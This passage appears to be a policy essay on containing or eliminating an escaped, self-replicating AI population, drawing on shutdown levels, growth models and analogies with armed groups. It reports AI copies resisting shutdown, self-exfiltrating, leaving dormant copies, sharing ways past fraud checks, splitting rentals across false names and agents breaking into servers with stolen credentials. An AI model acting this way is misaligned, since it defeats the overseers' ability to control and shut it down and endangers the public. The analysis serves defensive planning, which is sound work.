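- **Class 1** restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down regions of cloud computing or cutting parts of the network.
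- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including electricity. Billions of people could lose reliable medical care, food or water.

The right level depends on how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in important systems. Combining these two factors gives four scenarios.

| Scenario | Capability | How entrenched | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance rogue | Low | Little | Resists shutdown but is fairly easy to contain |
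| Self-exfiltration window | High | Little | Has just escaped and still depends on computers that officials can identify |
| ARA swarm | Low to moderate | Deeply | Many autonomous replicating agents on cloud servers and personal devices |
| Rogue AI | High | Deeply | Seeks power and has prepared for attempts to contain it |

The swarm most closely resembles a rogue AI population, although a highly capable AI could also run as many copies. The window offers the best chance of elimination, because officials might still be able to shut down every computer the AI was using. They would have to act fast, but the exercise suggests that they could spend a crucial week working out what had attacked them.

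The steps may also be less gradual than they look. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI too widespread for Class 0 would probably be in many data centres, not just two or three. If isolating one building failed, officials might therefore have to move straight to large regional shutdowns.

Class 2 is a gamble even in a real emergency. Let p be the chance that the AI will otherwise cause a catastrophe, s the chance that a shutdown prevents it, L the harm from the catastrophe and C the harm from the shutdown. The shutdown is worthwhile only if

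p × s × L > C

If p is 0.5 and s is 0.4, the catastrophe would have to be more than five times as harmful as the shutdown. Gruetzemacher wants governments to reduce C in advance by strengthening supplies of food, medicine and power. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown in time.

During containment, the plan lets the AI survive as long as it cannot operate freely. Officials must then neutralise it before they lift the restrictions, or the emergency will start again. For example, if they remove 99.9 percent of 10,000 copies, ten remain. If those double every day once the networks return, the population passes 10,000 again in ten days.

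Confirming that the last copy is gone may be the hardest part. A contained AI could leave behind hidden, dormant copies. A lack of activity would be weak evidence of safety, as it is with an armed group preparing a surprise attack. Officials would also be under heavy pressure to restore services.

Gruetzemacher's plan therefore aims for elimination, but it includes a fallback. Governments could keep some restrictions in place indefinitely, perhaps restoring electricity but not computer networks, or replace the networks and computers altogether. Gruetzemacher says this approach would certainly work but doubts that governments would choose it unless the damage was already close to existential. Indefinite restrictions would amount to a managed-threat doctrine, but would require far greater sacrifices than any government has made for one.

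The plan also assumes that preparation could deter an AI by making a takeover look less likely to succeed. Gruetzemacher acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon may take large risks anyway, because it has little to lose.

### Making it harder for a population to grow

Defenders could also use four layers of measures that do not depend on finding every copy of a rogue AI. They could delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by guarding model files against theft and limiting who can use the most powerful systems. They could defend likely targets by finding and fixing software flaws automatically, and detect hostile agents with decoy computers and shared warnings. They could disrupt active operations by cutting off computing power and money.

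The last of these is similar to Cyber Command's persistent engagement, and the approach as a whole aims to degrade and contain the rogue AI population. Suppose an AI must get past four independent safeguards to establish itself, and each stops half of the attempts that reach it. About six attempts in 100 would still succeed. The real figure could be much higher, since an AI that can defeat one safeguard may be good at defeating the others.

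Cutting off money and computing power may be the most useful measure against a large population. In the earlier example, a thousand copies needed $140 million a year. If cloud companies checked who was renting their chips, the population could find it much harder to spend that much unnoticed. It would then have to rely more on stolen computing power, which it could lose whenever an owner found the intrusion. These checks would do little against a small number of copies, or against models that could run on ordinary home computers.

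Small utilities and hospitals, which already struggle with basic security, are likely to be among the weakest targets. Governments could start helping them now, and this would help against human hackers even if a rogue AI population never appeared.

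## Could a rogue AI population be managed like a human armed group?

Governments can suppress an armed group for decades partly because people take years to train and most would rather not die or go to prison. AI copies would not have these limitations, but they would need computers to run on, and most computers belong to other people. Nobody has observed a rogue AI population, so any comparison with armed groups relies on laboratory tests, the incidents of 2026, ordinary malware and mathematical models.

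### What would favour the AI population

The most certain difference is that a rogue AI population could grow by copying itself instead of recruiting and training new members. Hamas replaced most of the fighters it lost after 2023, but the recruits had less training. A new copy of an AI model can do everything the original could as soon as it starts running. Companies already start thousands of copies for ordinary work. It is less clear how fast a rogue population could copy itself without permission, since every copy needs a computer to run on.

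*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) described tests at Anthropic of open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), only one of these models, GLM-5.2, completed the whole copying process. In four of five trials, it reached all eight machines in a closed network. The researchers also split a smaller model across 15 cheap Android television boxes, where it produced about 18 words a minute.

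The test conditions favored the AI. The machines had an open connection that required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers had engineered the setup to succeed. He is right that no AI spread by itself through real homes. But the results suggest that breaking into large enough machines is a bigger obstacle than copying. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

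An AI copy could also pass what it learns to all the others. Bombers in Iraq could borrow a design from Chechnya, but each still had to learn to build it. An AI copy that found a way past a cloud company's fraud checks could write down the method, and the rest could use it within minutes. This probably favours the AI population, though less clearly than its ability to copy itself does, because messages can expose copies to investigators and a shared note can spread a mistake or a trap planted by defenders.

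Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modelled what such sharing could do to growth. In each period the population loses a fraction μ of its copies. The copies also try to take over more computers. The attempt succeeds with probability p and, if it succeeds, adds κ new copies for each existing one. The population grows if

κp > μ

If the copies work separately, p does not depend on how many there are, so the population either grows at every size or shrinks at every size. If they divide the work and share what they find, p rises with their number. A small population may then shrink while a large one, running exactly the same model, grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups. Growth begins at

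threshold = n × [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

Here n is the size of the tested group, p₀ is that group's success rate, and β measures how much larger groups gain from working together. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time, the population needs a 20 percent success rate to grow, and β is 0.035. The threshold is then about 463 copies. A developer who tested only 16 copies would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe at any population size.

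Small changes in these numbers change the threshold greatly. If a better model let the group of 16 succeed 15 percent of the time, about 90 copies would be enough. If defenders instead removed copies 50 percent faster, the population would need about 21,000 copies.

The theory is partly good news for defenders, because a population that falls below the threshold keeps shrinking as long as the usual losses continue. In the growth model used earlier for armed groups, a handful of survivors can rebuild the whole organisation. But Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy, and it assumes that suitable computers never run short and that a larger population is no easier to detect. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published data on security tasks only cover teams of up to 16 agents. Nobody knows whether a real threshold exists or where it would lie.

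A rogue AI population may also become more capable suddenly. Gaza's armed groups spent years extending the range of their rockets, but a rogue population could steal a newer model or download a public release, and every copy might become much more dangerous within days. The threat could then become intolerable even if the number of copies stayed the same. This advantage depends on getting new models from others. Training its own would take far more chips than the population could easily hide, and without new models it would fall further behind the defenders each year.

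### Whether threats or bargains would work

Police can threaten gang members because they know what gang members want to avoid. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, doubted that this would work on software: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." Prison is no threat to a file, and a population of thousands of copies loses little when someone deletes one. Police using focused deterrence, the strategy that reduced shootings in Boston, would therefore have few threats to make.

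Heavy force can bring an armed group new recruits by creating grievances, for example when soldiers kill someone's relative. Deleting copies of a rogue AI would not add to its population in this way, so defenders could delete them as fast as they were able. However, a long internet shutdown might anger some people enough to help the AI.

Bargaining remains possible in principle. A system with goals of its own might accept limits in return for a fixed amount of computing power. Rohlf pointed out that agents could earn money legally, for example by freelance programming or finding software flaws for rewards, so a population would not necessarily have to steal. Identical copies might agree to the same terms more reliably than the members of a gang. But defenders could not easily check that every copy had kept the agreement, and copies that had changed over time might break it. Rewarding an AI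 for not attacking would also give it a reason to threaten more attacks, as El Salvador's truce did for the gangs.

This difference is the hardest to judge because it depends on what the systems are trying to achieve. The agents in the incidents of 2026 seem to have pursued only the tasks they had been given. Gruetzemacher distinguishes systems that deliberately undermine human control from those that escape it by accident, for instance when many agents compete for resources faster than anyone can supervise them. An accident of this kind does not call for threats or bargains. An automatic cut-off, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast, may be enough to stop it.

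### What would favour the defenders

Defenders' strongest advantage over rogue AI is that its copies need chips, electricity and usually money, whereas an armed group can survive in a desert with rifles and cash. This advantage is most reliable against large models, which need data-centre hardware. It is much weaker against small models on household devices, though these are also slower and less capable. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems still could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. Defenders should no longer count on this, because the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers.

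Identical copies of a program share the same weaknesses. In 2017 a security researcher halted the WannaCry worm by registering a web address that each copy checked before it spread. A method that detects or misleads one copy of a rogue AI might work on all of them. Defenders can be fairly confident of this early in an outbreak, but less confident later if the copies begin to differ.

Defenders could also study any copy they captured by running it thousands of times under slightly different conditions, which no interrogator can do with a prisoner. This method has limits, though. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of its own incidents, even though it had built the models involved. It did find that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in its production models over time, and it added tests for such behaviour, which its earlier checks had missed. Defenders would therefore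 probably learn more from a captured copy about what the other copies will do than about why they will do it.

Finally, defenders have AI too, and usually more computing power. In October 2024, Rohlf expected AI to help defenders far more than attackers, because it can find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. He thought no model could carry out sophisticated attacks at the time, but models have since broken into several real organisations. Even so, Sourbut describes today's cybercrime as "largely manageable" despite trillions of dollars in damage a year, and notes that much of the defence consists of finding flaws as soon as attackers do and fixing them. Well-funded companies may be able to keep pace with AI attackers, but a small hospital that installs repairs months late probably could not. A government that shut down every AI system in an emergency would also lose the AI it uses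 for defence.

### How pressure could change the population

Removing copies can leave behind those that are hardest to remove, just as arrests can leave the most careful criminals free. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) compares this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to cause later infections. Identical copies cannot evolve this way, but copies may inherit and revise instructions, notes and software, and some versions may then spread faster than others. If 1 percent of a population doubled every eight days and the rest every ten, the faster-growing group would make up half the population after about nine months, even though no individual copy had changed.

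Cadotte also proves that a rogue population can grow even while every family of copies within it is dying out. Say each rogue copy leaves an average of 0.8 successors before defenders remove it. Any one family then eventually disappears. But if 100 new copies escape from legitimate systems in every generation, the population settles at

100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500

If companies deploy more agents each year and escapes increase with them, the rogue population keeps growing. Defenders would have to reduce escapes as well as remove the copies already at large.

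Alternating between two effective methods can also fail. In an artificial example, defenders clear home computers one week and cloud servers the next. During a week of home sweeps, each copy on a server plants two copies on home computers that defenders have just cleared, then stops running. The following week, each home copy does the same on the servers, so the population doubles every week. If defenders swept home computers every week instead, a population that began on the servers would be gone after two weeks. The example is a reason to test defensive measures in combination.

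### How fast defenders would have to work

A population with plenty of room to expand grows at a rate r = ln 2 / T, where T is its doubling time. To hold it level, defenders must remove members at the same rate, so the average member can last for

1/r = T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × T

The table applies this to two illustrative cases, an armed group that doubles every three years and an AI population that doubles every ten days. Ten days is in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate of "a doubling time of days" for a population on household devices, a rate they consider slow.

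| | Armed group | AI population |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3 years | 10 days |
| Average survival that holds it level | 4.3 years | 14 days |
| Growth if defenders stop for 30 days | About 2 percent | Eightfold |
| Growth in a year if the average survival is 6 years or 20 days | About 7 percent | More than a thousandfold |

In the last row, defenders fall short by the same proportion in both cases. The AI population would probably run out of suitable computers before it grew a thousandfold. But an army that is slightly too slow against an armed group has years to notice and improve, while defenders against this AI population would have weeks. In the RAND exercise, officials needed a week to learn what had attacked them, and this population would grow by about 60 percent in that time.

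An average can also be misleading. Suppose defenders remove 95 percent of 1,000 copies within a day but cannot find the other 50, whose descendants are just as well hidden. This hidden population would reach 1,000 after about 43 days.

Automated systems would have to do most of the policing. No police force could get a separate court order for each of a million copies within 14 days, so governments would need standing authority to disable infected machines, including those whose owners had done nothing wrong.

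### How a small yearly risk adds up

Even if defenders held the population level, some residual risk would remain. If the chance of a catastrophe is q every year, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

No one knows the true value of q, so these figures are illustrations too.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance over 25 years | Chance over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 40 percent | 87 percent |
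| 0.1 percent | 2.5 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 0.25 percent | 1 percent |

The same arithmetic applies to terrorism, but a country can recover from most attacks and change its policy, as Israel did after October 2023. A rogue AI population might cause a disaster that left nobody able to recover or change policy.

The table uses the same risk for every year. If better defences cut that risk by a fifth each year, from 2 percent to 1.6 and then 1.28, the total risk would never quite reach 10 percent. If models improved faster than defences, it would pass 40 percent in well under 25 years. Management is therefore much easier to justify if defences are catching up with models in the meantime.

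Trying to eliminate the population would carry its own risk. Suppose an attempt that included widespread power cuts had a 10 percent chance of causing a comparable catastrophe and otherwise removed every copy. Over any period longer than about five years, the attempt would be safer than living with a 2 percent yearly risk. If an attempt that avoided catastrophe had only an even chance of removing every copy, the break-even point would be about ten years.

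### When to manage and when to eliminate

For weak and scattered systems, management may be the only option. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that some self-copying systems might spread widely while still being far from able to cause large-scale harm. They would resemble the old computer worms that still circulate among unpatched machines. Finding the last copy would take far more effort than its potential harm would justify, and nobody could be sure it was the last. *The Closing Window* warns that even if a developer had shared a dangerous model with only a limited group, verifying that nobody had copied it further would be extremely difficult.

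The case for eliminating a rogue AI population rests on the worst harm it could do. If a few copies could help make a pandemic virus or take control of weapons, no number above zero would be tolerable. The population's weakness may also be temporary, because one that seems harmless this year could obtain a much better model next year, after it has spread further.

Both arguments are sound, but for different populations. Management is reasonable if all of these conditions hold:

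- A few surviving copies could not cause harm beyond repair.
- Defenders can remove copies faster than new ones appear, including those that escape from legitimate systems.
- The copies have no easy way to obtain a much stronger model.
- Defenders would notice in time if any of this changed.

Elimination is necessary if a few copies could cause harm without a clear limit, even if defenders are keeping their number steady. It is feasible only if defenders can find all the computers involved, reach them at nearly the same time, and keep restrictions in place long enough to look for dormant copies. These requirements are easiest to meet just after an escape, so a government that waited to see whether an escaped AI was dangerous would probably lose its best chance to remove it. It is safer to try to eliminate every escaped AI immediately, and to settle for managing it only if that fails and the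 copies are weak.

The worst case would be a population too dangerous to tolerate and too widespread to remove. Defenders would have to keep suppressing it, even though the remaining danger was unacceptable, while they tried to lower the yearly risk and prepared another attempt to eliminate it.

Governments that choose management should decide in advance what would make them abandon it. Israel seems never to have settled how strong Hamas could become before its strategy had to change. With an AI population, a government could decide to abandon management if it found evidence that the copies were running a newer model, or that captured copies could do something specific, such as break into a power company's control system.

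### What permanent suppression would require

Suppression would mean watching a large part of the world's computing power as long as copies might survive. Chip makers would have to record who bought advanced chips, and owners of large data centres would have to report what they had. Cloud companies would verify customers' identities and look for accounts that behaved like self-copying AI. Internet providers would search for infected household devices.

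Even this would leave gaps. According to *The Closing Window*, it is very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored computer cluster, because advanced models are relatively small. Governments could monitor smaller clusters too, but the rules would then cover many more universities, small companies and hobbyists. A rogue population could also split its rentals among false names. A thousand copies that each needed eight chips could rent 80 chips under each of 100 names, and a rule that examined only customers with more than 1,000 chips would miss them all. To find them, rival cloud companies would have to compare customer records.

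Honest customers would bear much of the burden of screening. If 100 of ten million cloud customers were fronts for a rogue AI, a test that catches 95 percent of fronts and wrongly flags one honest customer in a thousand would flag 95 fronts and about 10,000 honest customers. If cloud companies suspended every flagged account during the investigation, thousands of businesses would lose service in each round of checks. If they waited to suspend accounts until they had investigated, some copies of the AI would survive past the 14-day limit.

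Organisations that deploy AI agents could reduce the number of escapes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests limiting agents' computing power, number of copies and total spending. Crawley and Tanaka recommend enlarging groups of agents gradually in controlled environments, measuring how their hacking ability grows, and repeating the tests for each new model. These measures help only before an escape. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that once agents are running across many organisations' systems, no party has the authority to shut them all down.

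For other people, the controls would be more than an inconvenience. Dissidents and people without accepted identity documents might be unable to rent computing power. Researchers who share models openly might have to stop, while companies that sell access to closed models could gain customers. Internet providers might cut off people who own cheap television boxes. Every country with large data centres would also have to take part, because a government or militia could shelter copies of the AI in return for money, as armed groups in Myanmar have sheltered online scam centres.

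The fairest way to fund this work would be to charge the companies that build and deploy AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that escaped agents' actions are still attributable to the organisation that first deployed them, so governments could make that organisation pay for the clean-up. That would be harder if the population had begun with a stolen or freely downloaded model. A levy on all large developers would cover those cases too, though careful companies would then pay for the mistakes of careless ones.
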